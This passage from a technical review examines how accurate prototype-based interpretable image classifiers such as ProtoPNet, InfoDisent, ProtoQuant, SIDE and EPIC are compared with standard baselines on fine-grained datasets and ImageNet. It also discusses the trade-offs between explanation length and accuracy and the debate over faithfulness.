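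Newer papers differ in how clearly they separate the images used to choose a network from those used to test it. Carretero and colleagues used validation images to choose the final version of each network, then tested OPAL and its baselines on separate images. Janusz and colleagues chose the version of ProtoQuant with the highest validation accuracy, and they describe their reported results as accuracy on the validation subset. If these were the same images, the reported accuracies are slightly too high.

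### Pretraining on iNaturalist

The tuned ProtoPNet leads by 7.7 points with ResNet-50, far more than with any other backbone, probably because of pretraining. ProtoPNeXt used ImageNet weights for the other five backbones, but its ResNet-50 came from ProtoTree and was pretrained on iNaturalist. iNaturalist includes many birds, so the backbone could already distinguish many species before training on CUB began.

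*This Looks Better than That* does not state whether the standard ResNet-50, at 78.7%, had the same pretraining. The accuracies suggest it did not, because moving from ResNet-34 to ResNet-50 adds only 2.7 points to the baseline, but 8.7 to ProtoPNet, 9.6 to Deformable ProtoPNet and 12.0 to the tuned ProtoPNet. A deeper backbone alone is unlikely to help the prototype networks so much more than the baseline.

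If a standard ResNet-50 with iNaturalist weights gained as much over ResNet-34 as the prototype networks did, it would reach between 84.7% and 88.0%. The tuned ProtoPNet would then be between 1.7 points ahead and 1.6 points behind. This estimate is no substitute for training the missing baseline, but it shows that pretraining could explain the entire lead.

The results on Stanford Dogs support the same conclusion. The tuned ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 reaches 66.8% there, compared with 85.4% for DenseNet-161. The paper mentions no change of weights for this experiment, so the team presumably used the iNaturalist backbone again. iNaturalist concentrates on wild species rather than dog breeds, so this backbone lacks the advantage that ImageNet weights give on these photographs. Struski and colleagues list 87.4% for a standard ResNet-50 on this dataset, which is 20.6 points above the prototype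 network. The same network leads by 7.7 points on birds, but both gaps provide little evidence about the effect of prototypes themselves.

On birds, the tuned ProtoPNet leads the baseline by an average of 1.7 points across all six backbones. Excluding ResNet-50, the only backbone without ImageNet weights, reduces the lead to 0.5 points. Without the two old VGG networks as well, ProtoPNet trails by 1.2 points.

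The same caution applies to other prototype networks with this backbone. On full CUB images, Struski and colleagues list TesNet at 87.3% and ST-ProtoPNet at 88.0% with ResNet-50, again against a baseline of 78.7%. Their baselines for ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 also match those in the ProtoPNeXt comparison. The baselines in both papers therefore probably come from the same measurements, so Struski and colleagues' table is not independent evidence that 78.7% is correct.

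### Different baselines for the same backbone

Three of the recent papers report quite different accuracies for the same standard networks. The table gives their baselines in percent, with OPAL's accuracy for comparison.

| Backbone and dataset | Struski and colleagues | Carretero and colleagues | Janusz and colleagues | OPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, CUB | 83.8 | 84.2 | 88.4 | 85.6 |
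| ResNet-50, CUB | 83.2 | 72.6 | 84.5 | 80.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, Cars | 91.0 | 87.8 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| ResNet-50, Cars | 93.1 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 84.3 |

For ConvNeXt-Tiny, the baselines differ by 4.6 points on each dataset. For ResNet-50, they differ by 11.9 points on CUB and 21.2 on Cars. These differences are larger than most reported gaps between prototype networks and standard classifiers.

The choice of baseline can reverse the result. With ResNet-50 on Cars, OPAL is 12.4 points more accurate than its own baseline, but 4.7 points less accurate than Janusz and colleagues' baseline and 8.8 points less accurate than Struski and colleagues' baseline. OPAL beats its own baseline in all four rows, Struski and colleagues' baseline in one, and Janusz and colleagues' baseline in none.

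Cropping explains some of the disagreement but not most of it. Struski and colleagues cropped the images in both datasets, while Carretero and colleagues cropped only the birds. On the birds, the two groups' baselines differ by 0.4 points for ConvNeXt-Tiny and 10.6 points for ResNet-50. On Cars, they differ by 3.2 points for ConvNeXt-Tiny and 21.2 points for ResNet-50. If cropping were the main cause, the differences should be more similar for the two backbones.

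The training procedures are a more likely cause:

- Carretero and colleagues trained every network for 30 epochs with the Adam optimizer and a fixed learning rate of 0.0001. With a batch size of 64 and a fifth of the training images set aside, this amounts to only about 2,250 updates on CUB.
- Struski and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent for their baselines, with initial learning rates between 0.01 and 0.1, and reduced the rate when the validation loss stopped improving.
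- Janusz and colleagues used stronger augmentation, including MixUp and CutMix, which combine pairs of training images. They also used label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions, and a learning rate that rose at first and then gradually fell.

A single low learning rate may work well enough for ConvNeXt-Tiny but leave ResNet-50 undertrained. This would explain why Carretero and colleagues' baselines are close to the others with ConvNeXt-Tiny but far below them with ResNet-50.

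Using the same procedure for OPAL and the standard networks does not solve this problem, because it shows only which performs better under that procedure. A user choosing between them cares more about which would perform better if each had the settings that suit it best.

The most accurate published baseline for a backbone is often the best reference, because a low accuracy may only mean that training went badly. The baseline should also have the same pretraining and cropping as the prototype network. For example, the 93.1% for ResNet-50 on Cars comes from cropped images, so it is not an entirely fair target for OPAL, which used full images. Janusz and colleagues do not describe cropping to bounding boxes, so their 89.0% may be the closer match.

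### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison that isolates the effect of the prototype layer should meet these conditions:

1. Both networks start from the same backbone weights, including the same pretraining dataset.
2. Both use the same training images, cropping and resolution.
3. Researchers spend the same effort on tuning each network, and let the learning rate, augmentation and length of training differ if the two networks need different settings.
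4. They choose the settings and the final version of each network on validation images, and use the test images only once.
5. They compare the baseline with published results for the same backbone, and explain any large shortfall before they interpret the gap.

OPAL's comparison meets the first two conditions and uses separate validation images, but its weak ResNet-50 baselines suggest that the standard networks needed more tuning. ProtoPNeXt tunes its prototype networks far more thoroughly and reports results chosen on validation images, but it describes no similar search for the baselines. Such a search would be practical, because ProtoPNeXt's cosine networks reached their best accuracy in under 100 GPU-hours per backbone and standard networks have fewer settings to tune.

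## Prototype networks on ImageNet

Undertrained baselines are less of a problem on ImageNet than on bird or car datasets, because anyone can download standard classifiers trained on ImageNet and check their accuracy against published figures. The validation set is also large enough to detect accuracy differences of about half a percentage point. Yet for years, prototype network researchers worked mostly with images of birds, cars and dogs. Struski and colleagues describe InfoDisent (2024) as the first prototype network with results on the full ImageNet dataset.

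### Obstacles to scaling the early designs

Struski and colleagues attribute the missing results to the poor performance of existing prototype models on ImageNet, but report no figures for these attempts. In the lecture slides *Interpretability and explainability of deep models*, Struski (2024) explains that prototypes capture local differences. This suits datasets of birds, dogs or cars, where the classes are variations on one general kind of thing, but not ImageNet, where the classes cover many kinds.

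Others point to the training procedure. Janusz and colleagues mention the resources needed to fine-tune the backbone. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) lists what earlier designs typically add to ordinary training: a prototype layer, alternating phases of freezing and fine-tuning, different learning rates for different layers, and special loss or distance functions.

With ten prototypes per class, as in ProtoPNet, ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require roughly 10,000 prototypes. The last layer would then have about 10 million weights, compared with 400,000 on CUB and about 2 million in the last layer of a standard ResNet-50. That is large but manageable, since the rest of a ResNet-50 has over 23 million parameters.

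Projection is also feasible on ImageNet, though repeating it several times slows training. Each projection requires running 1.28 million training images through the backbone, which produces about 63 million feature vectors, compared with 294,000 on CUB. This takes only a forward pass, while an epoch of training also needs a backward pass, which takes more computation, so one projection should take less time than one epoch.

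Tuning is probably the larger computational problem. Each search in *This Looks Better than That* took 12 days of compute on CUB. ImageNet has 214 times as many training images, so the same search with the same number of passes through the data would take about seven years of compute. Few groups would use that much to tune a design with a dozen interacting settings.

The effect of class variety is harder to judge. A part without a counterpart in other classes can be excellent evidence. A spout, for example, rarely appears on anything except a teapot or a kettle. But ImageNet also contains more than a hundred dog breeds, so a network has to separate closely related classes as well as very different ones. Early designs already struggled with closely related classes. ProtoPNet lost an average of 7 points of accuracy on Stanford Dogs, which variety between classes can't explain.

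### Prototype networks on PartImageNet

PartImageNet is a subset of ImageNet in which people have outlined the parts of each object. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola et al., 2026) trained PIP-Net and ProtoQuant on it, using as the backbone DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without class labels. To compare the networks, *DisParQ* trained a linear classifier on each network's prototype scores, and one on each of two summaries of the backbone's own features.

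One of these summaries is the class token, an extra vector that a vision transformer processes alongside the image patch vectors. It collects information from all the patches, and standard transformer classifiers usually predict the class from it. The other summary is the average of the patch vectors.

| Input to the linear classifier | Accuracy on PartImageNet (%) |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 class token | 89.3 |
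| ProtoQuant's prototype scores | 87.8 |
| PIP-Net's prototype scores | 87.5 |
| Average of DINOv2 patch vectors | 85.7 |

The prototype networks are 1.5 and 1.8 points less accurate than standard classifiers that use the class token, but 2.1 and 1.8 points more accurate than those that use the patch average. Whether prototype networks come out ahead therefore depends on which of two reasonable baselines they are compared with, even on the same backbone. A user would care about the class token, because it gives the most accurate standard classifier. The patch average is closer to the input a prototype network uses, since prototypes need features tied to a location in the image.

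These figures may also slightly overstate the accuracy of the prototype networks, because an ordinary linear classifier can give a prototype negative weight, which the heads of PIP-Net and ProtoQuant do not allow.

### How InfoDisent rearranges a trained network

InfoDisent starts from a classifier that already works and replaces only its head. The design rests on an observation about average pooling, which Struski explains in the slides. Let I be the grid of feature vectors, A the weight matrix of the standard linear layer and U any invertible matrix. Multiplying every feature vector by U and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and multiplying afterward:

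avg(U I) = U avg(I)

It follows that

A avg(I) = (A U⁻¹) avg(U I)

Mixing the channels in any invertible way and undoing the mixing in the last layer leaves the predictions exactly the same. Ordinary training does not favor keeping stripes in one channel and redness in another, so a single channel usually has no clear meaning.

InfoDisent looks for a mixture in which the channels do have a meaning. Its head works as follows:

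1. The frozen backbone turns the image into a grid of feature vectors with d channels.
2. The head multiplies every vector by the same orthogonal matrix U. This rotates the feature space but preserves all distances and angles. To keep U orthogonal during training, Struski and colleagues write it as exp(W − Wᵀ), the matrix exponential, where training can change W freely.
3. For each rotated channel K, the head keeps only the strongest positive and the strongest negative position. It computes max(ReLU(K)) − max(ReLU(−K)), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A channel whose values range from −1.2 to 3.0 gives 1.8.
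4. A linear layer with non-negative weights turns the d pooled values into class scores, and softmax follows as usual.

Each rotated channel counts as one prototype. For each prototype, the user sees the patches from the five training images that activate the channel most strongly.

The rotation matters because of the pooling step. Suppose a backbone has two channels, in which stripes appear as (0.6, 0.8) and redness as (−0.8, 0.6). An image with only a striped patch has pooled values of 0.6 and 0.8. Adding a red patch elsewhere in the image changes them to −0.2 and 0.8, so the first channel changes sign even though the stripes are still there. A rotation can move stripes to (1, 0) and redness to (0, 1). The pooled values are then 1 and 0 for the striped image, and 1 and 1 when the red patch is added. The two kinds of evidence no longer interfere, so training a classifier that uses only the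 extreme values encourages this rotation.

Taking a maximum normally lets only one position per channel influence training. InfoDisent instead uses the Gumbel-Softmax method, which adds random noise to the values and spreads the choice over several positions. Struski and colleagues lower the temperature, which controls how widely the choice is spread, from 1 to 0.2 during training and switch to choosing a single position at the end.

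The head's weights are non-negative, but a channel can still lower the score of every class that gives it positive weight, because its pooled value can be negative. ProtoPNet can lower a class's score only with negative weights.

### Accuracy with InfoDisent and ProtoQuant

The table gives ImageNet accuracies in percent for InfoDisent and ProtoQuant. The three transformer results for InfoDisent come from Struski and colleagues. All other figures, including InfoDisent's with the two convolutional backbones, come from Janusz and colleagues.

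| Network | Backbone | Baseline | Prototype network | Matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoDisent | ViT-B/16 | 81.1 | 79.2 | 1.9 |
| InfoDisent | Swin-S | 83.4 | 81.4 | 2.0 |
| InfoDisent | MaxViT | 83.4 | 83.3 | 0.1 |
| InfoDisent | ConvNeXt-Large | 84.1 | 82.8 | 1.3 |
| InfoDisent | ResNet-50 | 80.9 | 67.8 | 13.1 |
| ProtoQuant | ViT-B/16 | 80.7 | 80.1 | 0.6 |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Large | 84.1 | 82.9 | 1.3 |
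| ProtoQuant | ResNet-50 | 80.9 | 77.9 | 3.0 |

The prototype network is less accurate in every row, unlike on birds or cars. Apart from InfoDisent with ResNet-50, the losses range from 0.1 to 3.0 points. Struski and colleagues' claim that InfoDisent matches the classical models is fair for MaxViT, but its losses of about 2 points with ViT-B/16 and Swin-S are far larger than the sampling error on 50,000 images.

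Later work has reduced the loss further. SIDE, a sparser successor to InfoDisent by Dubovik, Struski and colleagues (2025), in *SIDE*, reaches 82.6% with a SwinV2-S backbone whose baseline is 83.4%, and OPAL trails its ImageNet baseline by 0.6 points. (EPIC, another method from 2025, explains an existing classifier without changing its predictions, so it has no gap to measure.)

### The 13-point loss with ResNet-50

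InfoDisent's result with ResNet-50 is inconsistent with the other results in the table and with InfoDisent's results on smaller datasets, where it loses at most 0.8 points with this backbone.

Part of the loss could come from the choice of baseline. PyTorch's image library, torchvision, offers two sets of ImageNet weights for ResNet-50. The older set is about 76% accurate. The newer set was trained with an improved recipe, described in PyTorch's *How to train state of the art models using TorchVision latest primitives*. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) lists its accuracy as 80.9%. Janusz and colleagues' baseline of 80.85% matches the newer set.

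Struski and colleagues don't name the weights they used, and they mention torchvision only for the augmentation in their ImageNet experiments. Their ViT-B/16 baseline matches the 81.07% that Janusz and colleagues give for the standard version of that network, so the two groups may well have used the same source. But if InfoDisent's ResNet-50 had the older weights, it lost about 8 points of accuracy rather than 13, which would still be the largest loss in the table.

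A shortage of prototypes is unlikely to explain the loss of accuracy. Dubovik and colleagues reasonably criticize InfoDisent because it cannot have more prototypes than its backbone has channels. With ViT-B/16 or SwinV2-S, the limit is 768 prototypes for 1,000 classes, and for ImageNet-22K, a larger version of the dataset, it would be fewer than one for every 22 classes. But ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, more than twice as many as ViT-B/16, and loses far more accuracy.

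An older experiment shows that the number of prototypes can matter on ImageNet when they carry less information. *Prototype-based Dataset Comparison* (2023) introduced ProtoSim, a method for comparing whole image collections rather than classifying images. With the DINO backbone, a linear classifier on top of ProtoSim reached 54.7% on ImageNet with 1,024 prototypes, 63.7% with 4,096 and 64.8% with 8,192. Most of the gain came from the increase to 4,096, or about four prototypes per class. InfoDisent does much better with fewer prototypes, though on different backbones. This may be because each of its channels passes on a positive or negative strength and its rotation preserves everything in the original features.

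There is some evidence that the rotation itself works less well on ImageNet. Struski and colleagues measured the correlation between channels before and after adding the InfoDisent head. On CUB and Cars, the correlation fell in seven of eight cases and stayed the same in the other. On ImageNet, it fell for two of six backbones, stayed the same for two and rose for two. This does not explain the loss of accuracy, because the correlation fell most for ResNet-50, which lost the most accuracy, and almost tripled for ConvNeXt-Large, which lost only 1.3 points.

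### ProtoQuant's codebook

ProtoQuant also keeps the backbone frozen, but it learns its prototypes separately from the classifier. The prototypes form a codebook, a list of vectors, or codes, that together represent the kinds of patches in the training images. As a rule of thumb, Janusz and colleagues use ten times as many codes as classes. For ImageNet that would be about 10,000, the same number ProtoPNet would need, although in ProtoQuant any class can use any code.

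ProtoQuant trains in two stages. The first assigns each feature vector z to the code c with the highest cosine similarity and moves that code toward the vector by reducing the squared distance ‖z − c‖². The feature vectors stay fixed and class labels are not used, so this stage is close to ordinary clustering. Because training pulls the codes toward real features from the start, ProtoQuant does not need ProtoPNet's repeated projection.

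In the second stage, the codebook also stays fixed and ProtoQuant trains a new head. At each position, the head converts the cosine similarities into scores that add up to 1 over all M codes:

p_m = exp(cos(z, c_m) / α) / Σ_j exp(cos(z, c_j) / α)

The constant α is 0.1. (The paper's formula uses α as a multiplier, but the paper also states that smaller values sharpen the competition between codes, which is true only if α is a divisor.) If a patch has a similarity of 0.9 to one code and 0 to the other 9,999, that code gets a score of 0.45 and each of the others about 0.00006. The head keeps each code's highest score over all positions, and a matrix of non-negative weights turns these scores into class scores.

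Janusz and colleagues tested on CUB how much the codebook itself reduces accuracy. They replaced every feature vector of a trained ConvNeXt-Tiny with its nearest code, kept the original classification head, and compared the result with ProtoQuant's own head on the same codebook. The standard network is 88.4% accurate.

| Codes | Original head on codes (%) | ProtoQuant head (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
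| 1,000 | 86.6 | 86.9 |
| 4,000 | 87.4 | 87.7 |
| 16,000 | 87.6 | 87.7 |
| 64,000 | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| 128,000 | 87.8 | 87.4 |

With 500 codes for 200 species, the original head loses 3.8 points, so a small codebook discards useful detail. With 4,000 codes the loss is only 1.0 point, and larger codebooks hardly change it. ProtoQuant's head recovers some of the loss when the codebook is small, because it uses the features' similarity to each code, which keeps some of the detail lost when codes replace the features.

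Janusz and colleagues don't report the same experiment for ImageNet, so it's unclear how much of ProtoQuant's loss there comes from the codebook and how much from the head. They suggest that the result depends on how well the backbone organizes its features. The losses fit that view, at 3.0 points with ResNet-50 and 1.3 with the larger and more accurate ConvNeXt-Large. But with ConvNeXt-Large, ProtoQuant has no real advantage over InfoDisent. The two differ by 0.07 points, less than the spread of 0.3 that Janusz and colleagues give for ProtoQuant.

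ProtoQuant's accuracy loss on ViT-B/16 again depends on whether the baseline uses the class token. ProtoQuant uses only the patch vectors, so Janusz and colleagues retrained the baseline to use the average patch vector, which lowered the baseline's accuracy from 81.07% to 80.70%. ProtoQuant scores 0.6 points below the retrained baseline and 0.9 below the standard one. Roughly 0.4 points of the larger gap therefore come from dropping the class token rather than from using prototypes.

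### Restoring the class token

DisParQ, which Pardyl and colleagues released in October 2026, comes closest to closing the accuracy gap on ImageNet. With a frozen DINOv2 backbone, it reaches 83.2% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for a linear classifier on the backbone's class token. On Places365, a large dataset of scenes, DisParQ reaches 55.3% and the linear classifier 55.4%. Both differences are small enough that they could be sampling error.

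DisParQ classifies an image by rebuilding its DINOv2 class token from prototypes. It selects at most 16 of its 1,024 prototypes for each image and assigns each location in the image to exactly one of them. For each selected prototype, it also stores an attribute, a code that records how this example differs from the typical one, such as the type of wheel. A small transformer learns to predict the class token from only these prototypes, their locations and their attributes. An ordinary linear classifier then uses the predicted token.

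DisParQ computes the class score with a transformer instead of a weighted sum of similarities, so it is not a prototype network in the sense used for the other results. The transformer can combine the prototypes in ways that a user cannot follow by adding up points. To explain a prediction, Pardyl and colleagues remove one prototype at a time, rerun the transformer and measure how far the class score falls.

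When Pardyl and colleagues removed the attributes, the accuracy of the linear classifier fell by 12.2 points. Evidently, much of the useful information lies in how each part looks, and not just in which parts an image contains and where they are. Prototype networks with a simple head keep some of this information in the strength of each match.

Some models that don't use prototypes also lose a little accuracy on ImageNet. Pardyl and colleagues list three that explain images through concepts learned on top of CLIP, a backbone trained on images and text. The three models range from 78.9% to 79.5% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for CLIP itself.

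### Why a frozen backbone narrows the gap

A frozen backbone gives the prototype head features that training has already made useful for classification. This helps especially on ImageNet, because the supervised backbones in the table above were trained on the same 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes. Averaging their features and applying a linear layer is enough to reach the baseline's accuracy, so the prototype head only has to preserve enough of the information that already separates the classes.

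ProtoPNet's training changes the backbone, which can damage features that the standard classifier relied on. The network would then have to relearn them under ProtoPNet's constraints. If the backbone is frozen, a bad prototype can harm the head but not the features.

The type of backbone may matter too. In a vision transformer, each patch vector can directly use information from all the others, which might help explain why ProtoQuant loses less accuracy with ViT-B/16 than with ResNet-50. It can't be the whole reason, because ProtoQuant loses only 1.3 points with ConvNeXt-Large, which is a convolutional network.

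Freezing the backbone also removes much of the computation that made the early designs hard to scale. On CUB, an epoch of ProtoQuant training takes 11.5 seconds with a frozen backbone and 22.0 seconds when the backbone is trained too. Every image still has to pass through the frozen backbone, which limits the saving. On ImageNet, Janusz and colleagues trained each stage for 30 epochs on four GPUs, which many university groups could do.

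This explanation is plausible, but none of the ImageNet results above isolate it. A direct test would train the same prototype head on the same backbone twice, once with the backbone frozen and once with it trainable. Janusz and colleagues compare the two only on training time. OPAL trains the backbone too and still comes close to its baseline, so freezing may not be essential. But its backbone also learned its features without prototypes before that training began. The small gaps on ImageNet therefore measure the accuracy lost when prototypes are added to a network that can already classify the images. Learning those features under the prototype constraint from the start could lower accuracy considerably more. Dubovik and colleagues note that early attempts such as ProtoPFormer, which they describe as training transformers from scratch, often fell short of their baselines.

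## What is given up to keep the accuracy

A prototype network can keep its accuracy by weakening its explanation. Ensembles do this by adding prototypes. In the ProtoPNeXt searches, requiring better prototypes eventually lowered accuracy. The small accuracy gaps of InfoDisent and ProtoQuant on ImageNet may reflect the same trade-off, because both let any prototype contribute to any class.

### How many prototypes a prediction uses

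With a SwinV2-S backbone, InfoDisent uses all 768 of its prototypes in every prediction. Dubovik and colleagues found that for one ImageNet photograph, only 21 of them had activations above a threshold of 0.2. The top four supplied 30% of the predicted class's score, so a user who sees only those four misses most of the evidence.

A network with few prototypes can still need long explanations. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, kept only the most activated prototypes for each bird image and checked whether the network still predicted the same class. ProtoPool, which has 202 prototypes for CUB, predicted the same class for 12% of images with ten prototypes and 39% with 100. ProtoPNet has about ten times as many prototypes but did so for most images with only ten.

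### How SIDE shortens the explanation

SIDE is Dubovik and colleagues' attempt to keep InfoDisent's accuracy with far fewer prototypes per prediction. It also uses a frozen backbone, but changes the head and its training:

1. A trainable 1×1 convolution expands the backbone's channels, for example from 768 to 2,048. The number of prototypes no longer depends on the backbone.
2. A sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns each class score s into a probability separately. Scores of 3 and −2 become 0.95 and 0.12, whatever the other classes score. With softmax, a class can get a high probability merely because its competitors scored low.
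3. During the first stage of training, any class weight that falls to zero stays there. The loss function gives less importance to wrong classes that already have a low probability, since the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet would otherwise outweigh the correct one.
4. Pruning keeps only the largest class weights, for example an average of ten per class, and sets the rest to zero. On ImageNet this leaves at most 10,000 weights, compared with 768,000 in InfoDisent.
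5. Fine-tuning adapts the network to the remaining weights. A final calibration stage encourages it to give exactly one class, the correct one, a probability above 0.5.

Pruning alone sharply reduces accuracy, and fine-tuning recovers most of the loss. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of prototypes per prediction in parentheses. The CUB and Cars images are cropped.

| Dataset | Backbone | Baseline | InfoDisent | SIDE |
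|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | SwinV2-S | 83.4 | 81.4 (768) | 82.6 (8.6) |
| CUB | ResNet-50 | 83.2 | 83.0 (2,048) | 82.7 (6.3) |
| CUB | DenseNet-121 | 81.8 | 82.6 (1,024) | 82.0 (5.5) |
| Cars | ResNet-50 | 93.1 | 92.9 (2,048) | 92.8 (7.9) |
| Cars | DenseNet-121 | 92.1 | 92.7 (1,024) | 92.3 (4.8) |
| Dogs | ResNet-50 | 87.4 | 86.6 (2,048) | 86.8 (6.5) |
| Dogs | DenseNet-121 | 84.1 | 83.8 (1,024) | 83.1 (7.3) |

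On the three fine-grained datasets, SIDE is on average 0.3 points less accurate than InfoDisent. That is a small loss, given that SIDE cuts the explanation from over a thousand prototypes to between five and eight.

On ImageNet, SIDE is more accurate than InfoDisent and gives far more concise explanations. Dubovik and colleagues report its accuracy as 82.6% in their table but 82.8% in the text, so it trails the baseline by 0.8 or 0.6 points. SIDE has more prototypes in total than InfoDisent (1,340 compared with 768) and a different loss function, and the comparison does not show which of these raised accuracy.

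Shortening the explanation further reduces accuracy more sharply. When Dubovik and colleagues kept an average of seven weights per class instead of ten, the number of prototypes per prediction fell from 8.6 to 6.9 and accuracy fell by a full percentage point, to 81.6%.

The count of 8.6 also omits some prototypes that affect the decision. It includes only those of classes with a probability above 0.5, or those of the top class if none reaches 0.5. These prototypes account for the predicted class's score. But SIDE predicts the class with the highest score, so a user who wants to know why it didn't predict a similar snake species has to inspect that species' prototypes too.

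### ProtoQuant with fewer prototypes per class

Janusz and colleagues measured the same trade-off on CUB with a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone. For each species, they kept only the prototypes with the largest class weights and set the other weights to zero. They first did this with the prototypes fixed, then repeated the tests that kept fewer prototypes, this time fine-tuning after pruning. The standard network is 88.4% accurate.

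| Prototypes per class | Fixed prototypes (%) | Pruned and fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 87.76 | — |
| 50 | 85.12 | — |
| 30 | 82.78 | — |
| 20 | 77.48 | — |
| 10 | 67.21 | 86.07 |
| 8 | 62.72 | 84.78 |
| 5 | 56.14 | 78.24 |
| 1 | 31.26 | 42.03 |

With fixed prototypes, limiting each class to ten lowers accuracy by 20.6 points. ProtoPNet also uses ten per class, so the limit is not unusually strict. ProtoQuant's small matched gap on birds therefore depends on evidence spread over many more prototypes than a user would normally look at.

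Fine-tuning recovers most of the loss and brings accuracy to 86.07%, leaving a gap of 2.3 points to the standard network instead of 0.6. This may be acceptable to someone who needs to read the explanations. However, tuning can move the prototypes away from the real image features they came from, and Janusz and colleagues do not report whether the tuned prototypes still match real patches as closely. Under a very strict limit of five prototypes per class, the network is 10 points less accurate than the standard one even after fine-tuning.

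### Prototypes fitted to a finished classifier

Another way to keep accuracy is to leave the classifier's predictions unchanged and look for prototypes that describe them, which makes the matched gap zero by construction. Researchers call these explanations post-hoc because they come after training.

*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, by Tan, Zhou and Chen, proposes this because earlier prototype networks "often under-perform their black box counterparts". In their ImageNet test with ResNet-34, ProtoPNet reached 65.5% accuracy and Deformable ProtoPNet 63.4%, compared with 75.1% for the standard network. TesNet and ProtoPool ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Tan and colleagues changed only the numbers of classes and prototypes in the published code, so better settings might narrow the gaps.

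Their own method splits the weight vector v of each class into a few prototypes:

1. Collect the feature vectors of all patches from training images of the class. Non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates data by adding up a few non-negative components, finds k initial prototypes p₁ to p_k. These often correspond to visible parts, such as a bird's head, wing and belly.
2. Choose a scale α_i for each prototype so that the sum of the scaled prototypes comes as close as possible to v.
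3. Compute the residual R = v − Σ α_i p_i, which is the part of the weight vector that the prototypes cannot express.
4. Divide the residual into k pieces r_i and add one to each scaled prototype. The refined prototypes α_i p_i + r_i now add up exactly to v.

The head is linear, so the class score is the sum of the refined prototypes' contributions, and the predictions stay the same. The division in step 4 is chosen so that the heat map of each r_i resembles that of its initial prototype.

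The residual is essential. Tan and colleagues compared the initial prototypes with the refined ones on ImageNet. CoC-Tiny, the third backbone in the table, treats an image as a set of points.

| Backbone | 3 initial prototypes (%) | 5 initial (%) | 10 initial (%) | Refined, any number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 16.4 | 20.4 | 28.4 | 75.1 |
| ViT-Base | 50.8 | 52.1 | 54.8 | 76.3 |
| CoC-Tiny | 45.1 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 71.9 |

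With ResNet-34 and three prototypes per class, 58.7 of the 75.1 points of accuracy depend on adding the residual. To see the problem with this, suppose a class has weights (2, 1, 3) on three features, and its initial prototypes are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). With the best scaling, the prototypes sum to (2, 1, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 0, 3). Splitting this equally produces the refined prototypes (2, 0, 1.5) and (0, 1, 1.5). They add up to the original weights, but both now contain the third feature, which has the largest weight and was in neither initial prototype.

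As with ProtoQuant, the result for ViT-Base depends on a baseline without the class token. The standard ViT-Base has the token and reaches 80.7% accuracy, so a user who switched from it would lose 4.4 points.

### EPIC and ProDG

*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) also mixes the backbone's channels with an invertible matrix, but undoes the mixing in the last layer. Unlike InfoDisent, it keeps average pooling and trains no new class weights, so the scores don't change.

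EPIC trains only the matrix, to make each channel "pure". A channel's purity is its value at the position where it is strongest, divided by the length of the whole feature vector there. In the vector (3, 4), the second channel has a purity of 0.8. Rotating the vector to (0, 5) raises that purity to 1. To explain a prediction, EPIC shows the channels with the largest positive contributions, each with five training images that strongly activate it.

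On ImageNet, EPIC has the same accuracy as the original classifier on all five backbones that Borycki and colleagues tested. The same comparison lists InfoDisent at 9.2 points below the standard ResNet-34 and 7.8 below DenseNet-121. InfoDisent's 13-point loss with ResNet-50 is therefore part of a pattern among older convolutional backbones, which makes a problem specific to ResNet-50 less likely. (One of EPIC's results on Stanford Dogs, 75.4% for a DenseNet-121 whose baseline is 84.1%, must be a misprint, because the method cannot change accuracy.)

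*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026), a successor, moves further from the original idea of comparing an image with training examples. It uses an image generator to create the pictures that illustrate each channel, which is useful when the training images are private, as in medicine. But the user then compares the photograph with synthetic pictures, which may reflect the generator's tendencies as well as the classifier's features.

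### The dispute over faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model used. The ProDG paper claims that leaving the predictions unchanged guarantees "absolute faithfulness to the classifier's original predictions". Tan and colleagues make a more detailed argument by testing whether the contributions of all image positions add up to the class score, and whether a position gets a contribution of zero exactly when it has no effect. Their method passes both tests, but ProtoPNet fails them because its heat maps highlight positions that max pooling discards.

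Tan and colleagues also found that their prototypes marked the same body part more consistently than those of earlier networks. With ResNet-34 on CUB, 62.3% of their prototypes were consistent, compared with 53.3% for TesNet, the best earlier network. This is some evidence that fitting prototypes afterward can produce good ones.

Carretero and colleagues object that EPIC and the method of Tan and colleagues "explain a representation they cannot reshape". If the classifier mixes a bird's beak and the branch behind it in one feature, no later step can make it learn them separately. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The objection is sound, but it concerns whether the prototypes are understandable more than whether they are faithful, because a faithful account of a feature that mixes two things may be confusing.

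Janusz and colleagues criticize post-hoc methods in general for often giving fragile or misleading approximations. This criticism applies better to methods that estimate which pixels matter than to exact decompositions like these.

A more serious problem is that exact decompositions are not unique. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that even faithful post-hoc explanations of language models can be arbitrary, and the same concern applies here. A weight vector can be written as a sum of three others in infinitely many ways, and EPIC could use any invertible matrix without changing its predictions. Tomczyk and colleagues point out that any linear head allows contributions that add up exactly to a class score. Identical accuracy therefore does not show that EPIC or Tan and colleagues found the right prototypes.

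An exact total doesn't help much if the user sees only some of the contributions to it. With ResNet-50, EPIC's contributions add up to the class score only when all 2,048 channels are included, along with the negative contributions that EPIC doesn't display.

Experiments with people give mixed results. Borycki and colleagues recruited 60 participants per dataset and showed them EPIC's explanations for the two highest-scoring classes. Participants had to guess which of the two the model had chosen, so chance accuracy was 50%. They were right 56.8% of the time on ImageNet and 55.0% on CUB. The figures for InfoDisent are higher, at 59.3% and 64.7%, but ProtoPNet's is only 51.5% on CUB. Building prototypes into a network therefore does not ensure a better result.

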